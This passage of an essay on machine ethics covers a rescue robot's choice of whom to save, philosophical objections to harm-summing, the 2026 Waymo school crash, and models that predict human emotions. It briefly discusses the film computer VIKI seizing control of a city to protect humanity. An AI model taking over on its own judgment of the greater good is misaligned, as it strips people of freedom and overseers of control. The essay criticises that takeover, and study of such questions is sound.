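- Lord Justice Robert Walker stressed that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, and he thought that separation was in Mary's interests as well.

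Surgeons separated the twins in November. Mary died and Jodie survived.

A system that accurately predicted feelings would have foreseen the parents' anguish at an operation they regarded as killing, but that prediction would not have resolved the case. If the system had given this anguish enough weight, it would have let both children die. The judges took the parents' views seriously but did not treat the strength of their feelings as a reason that could outweigh Jodie's life.

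The philosopher John Harris draws on the case in *The Immoral Machine* (*Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, 2020), which attacks the Moral Machine survey. He objects to researchers presenting the public's preferences as public agreement, then treating that agreement as moral permission to program cars that way. In his view, a popular preference about who should die cannot give anyone permission to kill.

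The twins' case supports his argument. The judges had to give public reasons about two particular children, and other lawyers could attack those reasons. A poll in favour of the operation would not have made it lawful, and Jodie needed it to survive whatever the public thought.

Awad and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, and that governments should know about them to explain unpopular decisions. That is a sensible use of a survey. But they also hoped for machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled on them. Harris's objection applies to that hope, and to engineers who train systems directly on the survey's answers.

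### Distrust of the machine that decides

Many people object to a machine choosing who lives even when they like the choice. In nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that participants preferred humans to machines for moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

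The two psychologists then tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, describing it as more expert, or making it seem more capable of feeling. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove.

A value-sensitive decision system takes feelings into account by predicting them, without necessarily having any. Participants cared about whether the machine could feel, so such a system may not answer their concern. A company could exploit that concern by giving its robot a warm voice and sympathetic phrases, which might make the robot seem more acceptable without improving its choices.

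People also care how an adviser reasons. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, reports four studies of trust in moral advisers, with 2,604 participants in total. Participants trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and they trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, such as sacrificing one person to save several. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

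If people distrust that kind of reasoning, adding the parents' grief to the robot's sum may not reassure them.

Distrust of an adviser doesn't show that the advice is bad. An adviser who recommends the option with fewer deaths may be right and still seem cold. People may also use the advice to judge the adviser's character and whether it would sacrifice them too. That is a reasonable worry about a stranger, but engineers can inspect and test a machine's rule in ways that aren't possible with a stranger's character.

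Some people want control over an AI more than sympathy from it, and better prediction of their feelings would not give them that control. The TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* describes a survey of 8,567 people in which three in four wanted to be able to take over an automated vehicle if something went wrong. The same share thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

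### A child hit near a school in Santa Monica

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 allows a comparison of injury figures with public feeling. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school at about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January. She hurried across the street between that car and a large SUV in front of it. A driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

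By a count of harms, this was a small event, and the company presented it as a success. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed below 6 mph and, based on the company's "peer-reviewed model", estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

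The comparison comes from the company, and peer review of a model does not confirm its result for this crash. The NTSB account does not include an impact speed or a conclusion about the cause.

Waymo's model also leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly, because it compares drivers who are already in the same situation when the girl appears. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. By Waymo's own figures, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253 here, so the same braking would have stopped a car travelling below about 15.9 mph before it reached her. This is a rough calculation, but driving little more than 1 mph slower might have avoided the collision.

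The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably speeding in the school zone. That is possible but unproven, because the car had just turned a corner and could have gained the last 2 mph after leaving the zone.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January that concerned the car's caution as well as its braking. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA would examine whether the car had been careful enough given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. A parent might ask the same question, which concerns expected harm. A rule that covered only the people the car's sensors could detect would miss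 the child who was about to step out from behind an SUV.

At least one local parent supported Waymo after the crash. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026) quotes Leonora Camner, a parent who campaigns for safer streets. She called any crash involving a child frightening, but blamed speeding and distracted human drivers for most of the danger and thought more Waymos would help. The angriest statement came from the Teamsters union, which said that robotaxis were "terrorizing our kids" and called for California to suspend Waymo's permit. The union also wants to protect drivers' jobs, so its statement is weak evidence of how parents felt.

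Surveys are better evidence that many parents are uneasy. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a poll of more than 3,000 American consumers. In areas that Waymo serves, 70% of parents would not let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 88% elsewhere. The article appeared eight days after the crash but doesn't say when the poll took place, so the parents may not have been reacting to the crash.

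A month after the crash, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Experience may reassure people, but those who already trusted the cars were also more likely to ride in one.

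In Waymo's own data from more than 220 million miles of driving, however, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, and 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, cites these figures in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* and adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. He thinks the public's double standard leads to more deaths by slowing the spread of safer cars.

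He is probably right that some of the fear is mistaken, and a machine that deferred to it could leave more children injured. But people also care about things that injury statistics aren't meant to measure. In late 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a well-loved cat in San Francisco. No person was hurt, so the incident would not appear in a count of human injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the cat had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to lure him out. Critics said a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong.

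Low injury totals can also hide dangerous behaviour. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 over school-bus safety violations. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus will usually hit nobody. Parents frightened by it are still responding to a real risk, which a good estimate of expected harm would include even when the injury figures do not.

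## Philosophical objections to a machine that sums harm

Some philosophers would object to the way the rescue robot chooses even if everyone trusted it and its estimates were always right. They developed their objections against people who reason like utilitarians, so we have to check whether each objection still applies to an agent that has no family, no plans for its life and perhaps no feelings.

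### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from danger. Most people think he may save his wife. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits a man to save his wife in situations like this. She might have hoped that being his wife was reason enough.

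Grau, who uses the example to interpret Spooner's complaint, calls this the integrity objection. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A man who saves his wife simply because she is his wife acts from a good motive.
2. An impartial theory such as utilitarianism can approve of the rescue only by adding a reason that would hold for anyone, such as the good that marriages do.
3. A man who needed that extra reason would be at a distance from his wife and from his own feelings.
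4. So the theory cannot make sense of a good motive without spoiling it.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, agrees that something is missing in such a man, but doesn't think accepting the theory has to make someone like him. He describes two devoted husbands. John says he takes special care of his wife, Anne, because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs best. Anne could reasonably feel hurt. Juan says he looks after Linda because he loves her, and gives a further reason only when a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. He then says that the world is better when couples can be this close, and that nobody could be if everyone kept asking who needed help most.

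Railton's defence depends on separating a standard for judging acts from a method of making decisions. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, judge acts by how much good they do. Someone can accept that standard without calculating before every act, just as a tennis player may win more often once he stops thinking about winning. In Railton's example, Juan loves Linda for her own sake, but he would live differently if he came to believe his way of life was morally indefensible.

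Railton accepts an awkward consequence of this defence. Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. When she is low, he pays for an extra visit with money that could have dug a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says the visit may be the wrong act, but that Juan may still have the best character available to him, because a less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

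Cocking and Oakley (1995) reply to Railton that the problem comes from the consequentialist's underlying dispositions, so keeping the calculation out of his motives doesn't help. Railton had already pointed out that most real commitments are conditional on something, but it matters what the condition is. Few people would mind a friend who would leave if they became cruel, but many would mind one who would leave if a needier stranger turned up.

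Utilitarians have another reply, which *The Alienation Objection* calls subsumption. On this view, wanting the best outcome can consist in caring directly about each person it affects, so nobody has to care about an abstract total.

### A robot with no wife to save

Grau doubts that the integrity objection has much weight against machines, since the film's robot has no wife from whom calculation could distance it. A robot's makers largely decide whether it has projects that could conflict with impartial morality, and they can leave such projects out. He thinks it may even be immoral to give a robot a life of its own and then make it subordinate that life to impartial calculation.

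Railton's defence also applies differently to a machine. Several of his reasons for not calculating depend on human weaknesses, since people are slow in emergencies and act awkwardly when they worry about how to act. The film's robot had both percentages in time to use them. A designer might still have reasons to build a robot that doesn't calculate, for instance if its estimates were poor, but those reasons would have nothing to do with the robot's integrity.

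The girl's parents do have commitments, however, and the robot could act for them. Taurek (1977) argues in *Should the Numbers Count?* that if a person may protect himself from a loss instead of protecting a stranger, someone else may make the same choice on his behalf, unless it is wrong to care about his welfare as much as he does. By the same reasoning, if the girl's father may swim to her, a robot may go to her on his behalf.

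Taurek makes an exception for people with special obligations. He imagines a volcanic island with many people stranded at the north end and a few at the south. If the captain of the only Coast Guard ship went south first because his friends were there, he would breach his duty, since everyone on the island has an equal claim to the ship. Most people would more readily forgive a private boat owner who did the same. A city's rescue robot is like the Coast Guard ship, while a robot the girl's parents had bought is more like the private boat.

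Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that what excuses the father also excuses his helper. We may excuse people for saving themselves or a friend because requiring them to give up so much would be too demanding. A bystander who loses nothing either way has no such excuse, and neither does a robot. This seems right about a public robot, though parents who owned the robot would still lose their daughter if it swam past her.

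### The separateness of persons

Williams's objection concerns the person who acts, while John Rawls's objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) concerns the people affected. It makes sense for someone to have a painful operation to walk comfortably later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls thought utilitarianism extended this reasoning to a whole society, as if all its members were a single person. But they are separate people, and one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss, so a larger total is not enough to justify imposing that loss.

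Grau illustrates this with a doctor who takes the organs of a healthy but lonely and unhappy man to save five patients. If the five would together have more happiness than he would, a utilitarian sum favours killing him. Most people think killing him would violate his rights.

Engineers can avoid the integrity objection by building a robot without commitments, but Grau thinks no redesign of the robot can avoid the objection about rights. That objection depends on what happens to the man, who has the same right not to be killed by a machine as by a surgeon.

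In the film's version of the case, the computer VIKI takes over the city because it predicts that humanity will otherwise destroy itself. As Grau notes, the film gives no reason to think the prediction is wrong, and VIKI's robots try to avoid killing anyone. A viewer who still thinks the takeover is wrong therefore can't object that VIKI miscalculated.

Utilitarians can deny that their theory disrespects people. Railton points out that consequentialists have their own idea of respect, which is that everyone's good has an equal claim on us. Critics can list cases in which maximising the good means using somebody, and consequentialists can answer with cases in which following a rule leaves people worse off than they needed to be. Railton suspects that neither side can show that its idea of respect is more serious without assuming what it wants to prove.

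Grau's argument is much stronger against VIKI than against the robot at the river. The doctor kills a man who would otherwise have lived, and VIKI takes away people's freedom, but the robot at the river only chooses whom to help. For the same reason, the German ban on sacrificing bystanders hardly applies to that robot. A designer could therefore forbid a robot to harm anyone for the sake of a better total, but allow it to compare totals when it chooses whom to help.

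### Should the numbers count?

Taurek objects to adding people up even when the only question is whom to help. In his main example, he owns a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. If he knew none of them, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance, though most people would save the five. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

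Taurek responds to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking for whom they are worse. The one person's death is worse for that person. Each of the five would also lose only their own life, so no one would suffer a loss five times as large. In the same way, many people's slight headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one because the five together would be worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what their lives mean to them, and he doesn't think their losses can be added.

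Taurek also argues from what David may do. If David owned the drug, he would wrong nobody by taking it. If a friend of David's owned it, the friend could give it to him. But Taurek thinks a duty to save the five wouldn't disappear just because the drug's owner liked David, so he doubts there is one.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) examines a simpler case in which we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek argues that the second stranger would be permitted to save his own arm, and that our duty must be the same as his, so we can't be obliged to save the life. Parfit questions whether our duty has to match the second stranger's, since the arm isn't ours.

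Parfit also argues that equality, which Taurek appeals to, supports saving the larger group. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." His reasoning is that if we give equal weight to saving each person, saving more people carries more weight.

Lawlor calls this part of the debate a stalemate, because Taurek simply denies that five deaths are worse than one except from somebody's point of view. But Lawlor finds faults in Taurek's examples. We hesitate to ask David for the drug partly because it belongs to him. If David and five other sick hikers found the medicine in the wilderness, he might well think it selfish to insist that his life should count as much as the other five combined. Even if it is permissible to save David, saving the five could still be better.

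These criticisms seem correct, and they remove most of the support for Taurek's claim that numbers never matter. They do less to weaken his idea that everyone should get a chance. Lawlor keeps that idea but weighs it against the number of people saved. He thinks a coin toss might be right when the choice is between saving a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001.

### When the robot can save only one of two people

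At the river there is one person in each car, so counting people produces a tie. Parfit's slogan doesn't settle whether to save Spooner or the girl unless we also count their chances of survival, which are higher for Spooner.

Taurek's view is harder to apply, because the drug in his example always works, while the robot's rescue may fail. A fair coin would give Spooner and the girl the same chance of a rescue attempt but very different chances of surviving. To make their chances of surviving equal, the robot would have to use a lottery that picked the girl about 80% of the time.

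| What the robot does | Spooner's chance of survival | The girl's chance of survival | Average number saved in 100 such rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the person with the better odds | 45% | 0% | 45 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 22.5% | 5.5% | 28 |
| Uses the weighted lottery | 8.8% | 8.8% | 18 |
| Always goes to the girl | 0% | 11% | 11 |

The weighted lottery usually does what Spooner wanted, and it requires no information about the girl's age or her parents. But it reduces Spooner's chance of survival by about 36 percentage points to raise the girl's by fewer than nine. Taurek may not be committed to the lottery, since Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* that his position is weaker than a requirement to give everyone an equal chance of rescue.

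Lawlor extends his compromise to rescues with unequal odds. A robot that followed it might toss a coin if one person had a 45% chance of being saved and the other had a 44% chance, since the toss would barely lower the odds of a successful rescue. The case for a coin toss is much weaker when the gap is as wide as the one at the river, though the compromise doesn't specify exactly how wide a gap rules it out.

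Taurek himself allows a way for numbers to matter. The islanders might all agree, before anyone knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, that the ship should save as many people as possible. Each would accept this to improve their own chances of being saved, without believing that several deaths are worse than one. This resembles Geisslinger's argument about engineers who write a car's program before they know who will be in a crash.

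The same reasoning favours the film's rule. If the robot always went to the person with the better odds, someone who was equally likely to be in either car would have a 22.5% chance of surviving, compared with 14% under the coin toss and about 9% under the weighted lottery.

But Taurek notes that the agreement no longer holds when people know in advance which side they will be on. Islanders who always live in the less populated south would get less from the ship than northerners who paid the same. The same could be true of children if they were regularly harder to rescue than adults. Their parents would know that a robot following the best odds would usually leave the child. They could reasonably object that the rule doesn't serve everyone equally, and this objection about fairness would apply even if nobody grieved.

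### Does a moral machine have to feel?

Another objection is that a machine without feelings can't understand what a death takes away. We can set it out as follows:

1. To choose well between two victims, an agent must grasp what each loss means to the people who suffer it.
2. Nobody can grasp this without being able to share feelings.
3. The robot can't share feelings.
4. So the robot can't choose well.

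Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which is that knowing what another person feels (cognitive empathy) is not enough without sharing the feeling (affective empathy).

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern defend a similar view about medicine in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022). They argue that care depends on genuine emotional connection with the patient, which a machine can't provide however well it recognises distress. A patient who has just received a terrible diagnosis wants somebody to be concerned, and a machine that only simulates concern may deceive her.

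This is a good reason not to have a robot tell the girl's parents that she has drowned. It is a weaker reason not to have a robot attempt the rescue, because Spooner and the girl need it to reach them more than they need it to care.

*Preventing Antisocial Robots* (Christov-Moore et al., 2023) argues more broadly that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and displaying emotions while neglecting affect, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour in machines. An agent that can read people well but isn't troubled by their suffering has no built-in reason not to exploit them. The paper proposes making machines themselves vulnerable, so that they have something at stake and can develop full empathy.

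Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a fuller version of the Andersons' reply that a machine can take feelings into account without having any. He accepts that sharing feelings helps people understand one another, but thinks a machine could learn to model people's inner states from their behaviour and give their goals weight for their own sake when comparing possible actions.

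Railton compares this to translation. The French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" sounds wistful, and a good translator writes "snows of yesteryear", not "snows of previous years". He thinks a machine could make that choice without feeling nostalgia. The comparison supports the idea that a machine can represent a feeling it doesn't have, but it doesn't show that the machine would care about that feeling, since a translator can translate a text perfectly without being moved by it.

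Railton also mentions governments and corporations, which have no single consciousness or emotions but can still keep agreements and hold themselves to rules. However, the people who run them do have feelings, which weakens this evidence.

We can't assume that a machine without shared feelings would behave like a psychopath. Psychopaths lack affective empathy, but Railton cites research that finds they also have trouble with attention and impulse control, and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes even for themselves. Some of the harm they do may come from those other problems.

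Some researchers take a middle position. In *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), Steve Torrance and Ron Chrisley suggest that an ethical medical machine should at least model the relevant aspects of consciousness, even if it doesn't reproduce them. In another chapter, David Casacuberta and Jordi Vallverdú argue that such machines need to detect and mimic empathy. Mimicking empathy may comfort a patient, but it doesn't affect whether the machine makes a good decision about her.

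Railton's position is more convincing for a robot with a narrow job, as long as the robot gives weight to people's interests. Human rescuers often do so out of fellow feeling. Taurek says he would take little interest in saving people if they weren't creatures like him, who care what happens to them. A robot without that motive depends on the weights its designers gave it. Christov-Moore and colleagues are right to worry that those weights might fail in situations nobody planned for.

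### What better predictions of feelings could change

A feeling predictor helps most in answering the objection that the machine can't grasp what is lost. If "grasp" means foreseeing how the parents would feel, researchers can test the predictor by comparing its forecasts with what bereaved parents report. If it means being moved by their grief, better forecasts won't answer the objection.

Predicting grief doesn't resolve Williams's objection that a husband shouldn't need an impartial reason to save his wife, and it may strengthen that objection. The parents want somebody to rescue the girl because she is their daughter. A robot that counts their predicted grief rescues her only if that grief is large enough to change which choice causes the least harm, so it treats their love as an impartial reason. Their own robot could respect their commitment much more simply by following an instruction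 to save her first.

Predictions of people's feelings could still be useful before anyone is in danger. Juan defended close relationships partly by describing how people would live without them. When choosing between rules, designers could likewise predict how families would feel about living under each one. The robot then wouldn't have to compare two families' grief at the river.

Taurek's objection applies to a system that adds up mourners' grief. Suppose it treated each mourner's grief as equal to a fifth of a death. Spooner has one mourner, his grandmother, so saving him would be worth 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54. If the girl had 20 mourners, saving her would be worth 0.11 × 5 = 0.55, and the robot would leave Spooner to drown. Taurek would say that none of those 20 people stands to lose as much as Spooner does, and that no one suffers their combined grief.

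Counting grief also makes Rawls's objection more pressing. The man in Grau's hospital example is lonely, so this would further weaken the case for sparing him. A ban on killing patients for their organs would protect him no matter how few people would miss him.

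## How models predict what people would feel

In the sum with 20 mourners, the amount of grief was given. A real robot would have to estimate it, perhaps from a few seconds of video or a short description of the crash. Researchers have built three main kinds of model to predict feelings. Appraisal models infer a feeling from what a person wanted and expected. Ranking models learn a score from people's comparisons of outcomes. LLMs answer a question about how someone would feel.

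### Appraisal models

According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions come from how a person evaluates an event. She judges whether it matters to her goals, whether it helps or hinders them, whether she expected it, whether she could control it, and who was responsible. Suppose one child dies after a long illness and another drowns because a robot swam to someone else. The theory predicts more shock and anger in the second child's parents, although a rule that counts harms would record one death in each case.

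People's appraisals of emotional scenarios mostly fit the pattern that earlier research predicts for each emotion. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for eight of twelve emotions. It was positive but not statistically significant for guilt, surprise, pride and boredom.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) cites a classifier that chose from 14 emotions and matched the one people reported for 51% of 6,000 real events. But people first had to rate each event on 25 appraisals, and a rescue robot couldn't collect those ratings before acting. The paper's own model infers the appraisals from just a description of what happened.

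It covers one situation, a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players, Arthur and Bella, secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they promise each other to split. About half of real players do split.

The model predicts Arthur's feelings in three steps:

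1. It infers what he wanted and expected from the choice he made. This is called inverse planning, because the model simulates how players with different preferences would choose, then reasons backwards from the choice to the preferences.
2. It computes his appraisals by comparing the result with what he expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
3. It converts those appraisals into 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, relief and joy, using weights learned from human observers' predictions.

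### Arthur splits and Bella steals

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. Arthur values a result as:

value = m × (his winnings) − a × (how far ahead of Bella he ends up) − b × (how far behind her he ends up)

The weights m, a and b measure how much Arthur cares about money, not taking advantage of Bella, and not losing out to her. In this example, the whole pot counts as 1, and Arthur thinks Bella has an 80% chance of splitting.

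A fair-minded Arthur might have the weights m = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Splitting is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 to him on average, and stealing is worth 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.16. For a greedy Arthur with m = 1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, splitting is worth 0.30 and stealing is worth 0.72.

The model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. With a moderate amount of randomness, the fair-minded Arthur splits 82% of the time and the greedy one 11%. If the two were equally likely at the start, then after Arthur splits, the probability that he is fair-minded is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.11), or about 88%.

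The fair-minded Arthur's appraisals then depend on what Bella does:

| Appraisal | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result to Arthur | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Difference from the 0.14 he expected | +0.16 | −0.64 |
| Change if Bella had chosen differently | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| Change if Arthur had chosen differently | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Houlihan and colleagues' model learned that gratitude rises when the other player could have taken advantage and didn't. It also learned that envy rises when a player ends up further behind than he expected and would have done better if the other player had acted differently. So it predicts gratitude in the first column and envy in the second.

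The full model treats extra money as less and less valuable and has three more weights for how Arthur wants the audience to see him. It also averages over many possible versions of Arthur, while this example has only two.

The researchers fitted the emotion weights to 554 people's predictions and tested the model on predictions from another 1,512. It scored 0.854, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.762 when they stopped the model from inferring anything from Arthur's choice. A version in which players cared only about money scored 0.663 and largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. Observers evidently expect feelings to depend on how a loss came about, and a model given only the size of the loss would miss this.

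All these scores compare the model's predictions with those of observers. Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the players felt the predicted emotions, because they wanted to explain how people predict emotions, including their mistakes. They also left out hope and fear, which concern future events.

The game suits the model because two choices and a sum of money describe it completely. A car crash has no such list of payoffs, and Houlihan and colleagues accept that less constrained situations will need more general methods. Ong, Zaki and Goodman had already listed hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning about emotions as future work in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (2018). A rescue robot needs this kind of reasoning because the parents' feelings depend on which car it swims to.

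### Learning a score from pairs

Most people find it hard to say how unpleasant an outcome is on a scale from 1 to 10, but easier to say which of two outcomes is worse. Ranking models use these easier judgements. A neural network, written f, takes in a description or a video and produces one number. During training it sees pairs that people have ranked, and adjusts its numbers to fit. It treats the difference between two scores as a probability:

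P(j is pleasanter than i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(j) − f(i)))

This is the logistic function. Two equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for outcome j gives 88%. If people did prefer j, the loss for that pair is −log P, or about 0.13. If the network had instead given the other outcome a lead of 2, P would be 12% and the loss 2.13. Training reduces the average loss, which raises the preferred outcome's score relative to the other's.

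This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so no score marks the point where an outcome stops being pleasant and becomes unpleasant. The size of the differences is also unreliable, because a large gap may reflect a long training run more than a strong feeling. Researchers often keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and once a network orders all of those correctly, it can reduce the penalty further just by moving its scores further apart.

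This matters in the river case because the break-even weight of 4.1 is a ratio. A ranking model could learn that a child's death is worse for her parents than a stranger's death, but its scores wouldn't show whether it is twice or ten times as bad.

### The ETHICS scenarios

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this method. Its ETHICS dataset includes a utilitarianism task with about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Online workers wrote pairs of similar scenarios and ranked the two in each pair by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. Other workers then ranked them again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement. In one pair, the narrator bites into something that looks tasty and finds it sour. It is an apple in one scenario and a laundry detergent pod in the other.

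The best model ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On a harder set, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial clues, it got 67.4%. A crude method that averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order got 67.9% on the ordinary test but only 42.6% on the harder one. So a model could probably beat guessing on the ordinary test by relying on words such as "cancer".

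Hendrycks and colleagues also examined how another of their models scored single scenarios. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, but winning $101,000 scored 14.9. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. The model gave "Everyone on Earth died" a higher score than getting into a severe car accident.

They describe that last result as insensitivity to scope. The task may partly explain it, because workers ranked how pleasant a situation was for the person in it, and the sentence about everyone dying has no narrator whose feelings they could rank. The model did score diverting a runaway train from three people to one above letting it hit the three, but that is a single example.

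These models are now mostly of historical interest, and current LLMs are very unlikely to make such crude mistakes as often. But the missing zero and the unreliable gaps come from the training method, so a stronger network trained the same way would still have them.

### Feelings about a video

A robot at a crash would start with camera images rather than text. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) built two datasets to test whether models can predict people's feelings from video. They removed the sound so that the models had to rely on the images.

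The first dataset has 61,046 video clips, each about 14 seconds long. An average of 13 people watched each clip and reported which of 27 emotions it most strongly evoked, and how intensely. Neural networks then learned to predict the spread of answers. The top prediction of the best network, VideoMAE, was among viewers' top three emotions in 68.9% of test clips. Guessing at random would achieve 11.1%, but always answering "amusement" is a fairer comparison and would achieve 35.7%, because amusement was among the top three emotions for that share of the clips.

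The second dataset has 26,670 of these clips and concerns valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Nine people compared each pair of clips, and Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair only if at least eight of them agreed on which was more pleasant. They trained networks with the same ranking loss as in ETHICS. The most accurate network, STAM, uses 16 frames from each clip. It ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly after first being trained to recognise human actions in other videos, and 63.4% without that training.

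The model judged pairs of clips with 86.7% accuracy, but it put only 44.6% of lists of three or four clips in the right order, compared with 17% for guessing. If its mistakes were independent, its accuracy on pairs would give correct lists about 65% to 75% of the time, so the lists probably contained closer comparisons than the average pair. A robot choosing among several bad outcomes would face the same difficulty.

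The rule that eight of nine people must agree also makes 86.7% look better than it is, because it removes the comparisons that divide people. Comparisons of grief for one person with grief for another could easily be among them. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using the annotations in deployed systems, because the annotations may not represent people from different cultures or any particular individual.

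The viewers also didn't know the people in the clips. Someone watching a silent clip of a stranger's car sinking may feel horror for a few seconds, but that reaction is a poor guide to what the passenger's mother will feel for years.

### Asking an LLM

An LLM needs no special training on ranked outcomes. An engineer describes an event, asks how someone would feel about it, and gives the model a scale or a list of emotions to choose from. The model answers using patterns in its training text, which includes many accounts of how people felt. This makes LLMs far more flexible than a model of one television game. The engineer could describe the river, the two cars and the girl's parents and would always get an answer, but it would be harder to know whether the answer was right.

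Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave GPT-4o and four smaller models words and pictures that people had rated in earlier studies. For words, GPT-4o's ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and 0.79 for arousal (how calm or excited it is).

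These correlations are high, but they only measure whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A model that rated every sad word two points too low could still score 1. The human ratings were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A single word is also much simpler to rate than an event in somebody's life.

### Comparing LLMs with the person who was there

In *CAREBench*, a more demanding test, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event, rate it on 22 appraisals, and report what they had felt. For each of 500 stories, they also recruited five strangers to read it and guess the narrator's answers. Six LLMs did the same task, and the researchers scored the strangers and the models against the narrator's own report.

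The two strongest models were GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic. In this table, a lower error is better, and a higher score for naming emotions is better:

| Task | Human observer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the strength of negative feeling | 0.324 | 0.251 | 0.237 |
| Error in the strength of positive feeling | 0.259 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Score for naming negative emotions | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
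| Score for naming positive emotions | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.490 |

Both models judged the strength of feelings and named negative emotions better than the average stranger. They did worse at naming positive emotions and often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. That weakness partly depends on the scoring method, since Claude scored slightly higher than the strangers when the researchers pooled all the answers before computing the score.

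Strength on negative feelings matters more for predicting grief, but the comparison with people may overstate it. The human figure is an average over individually scored guesses, which vary a lot. Averaging five strangers' guesses for each story before scoring them would probably have reduced their error.

The stories also contained part of the answer, because the chatbot that interviewed the narrators to help them write asked, among other things, how the situation had left them feeling. The human observers had the same clue, so the comparison is fair. But recognizing a feeling in a story is easier than predicting it in advance, as the rescue robot would have to.

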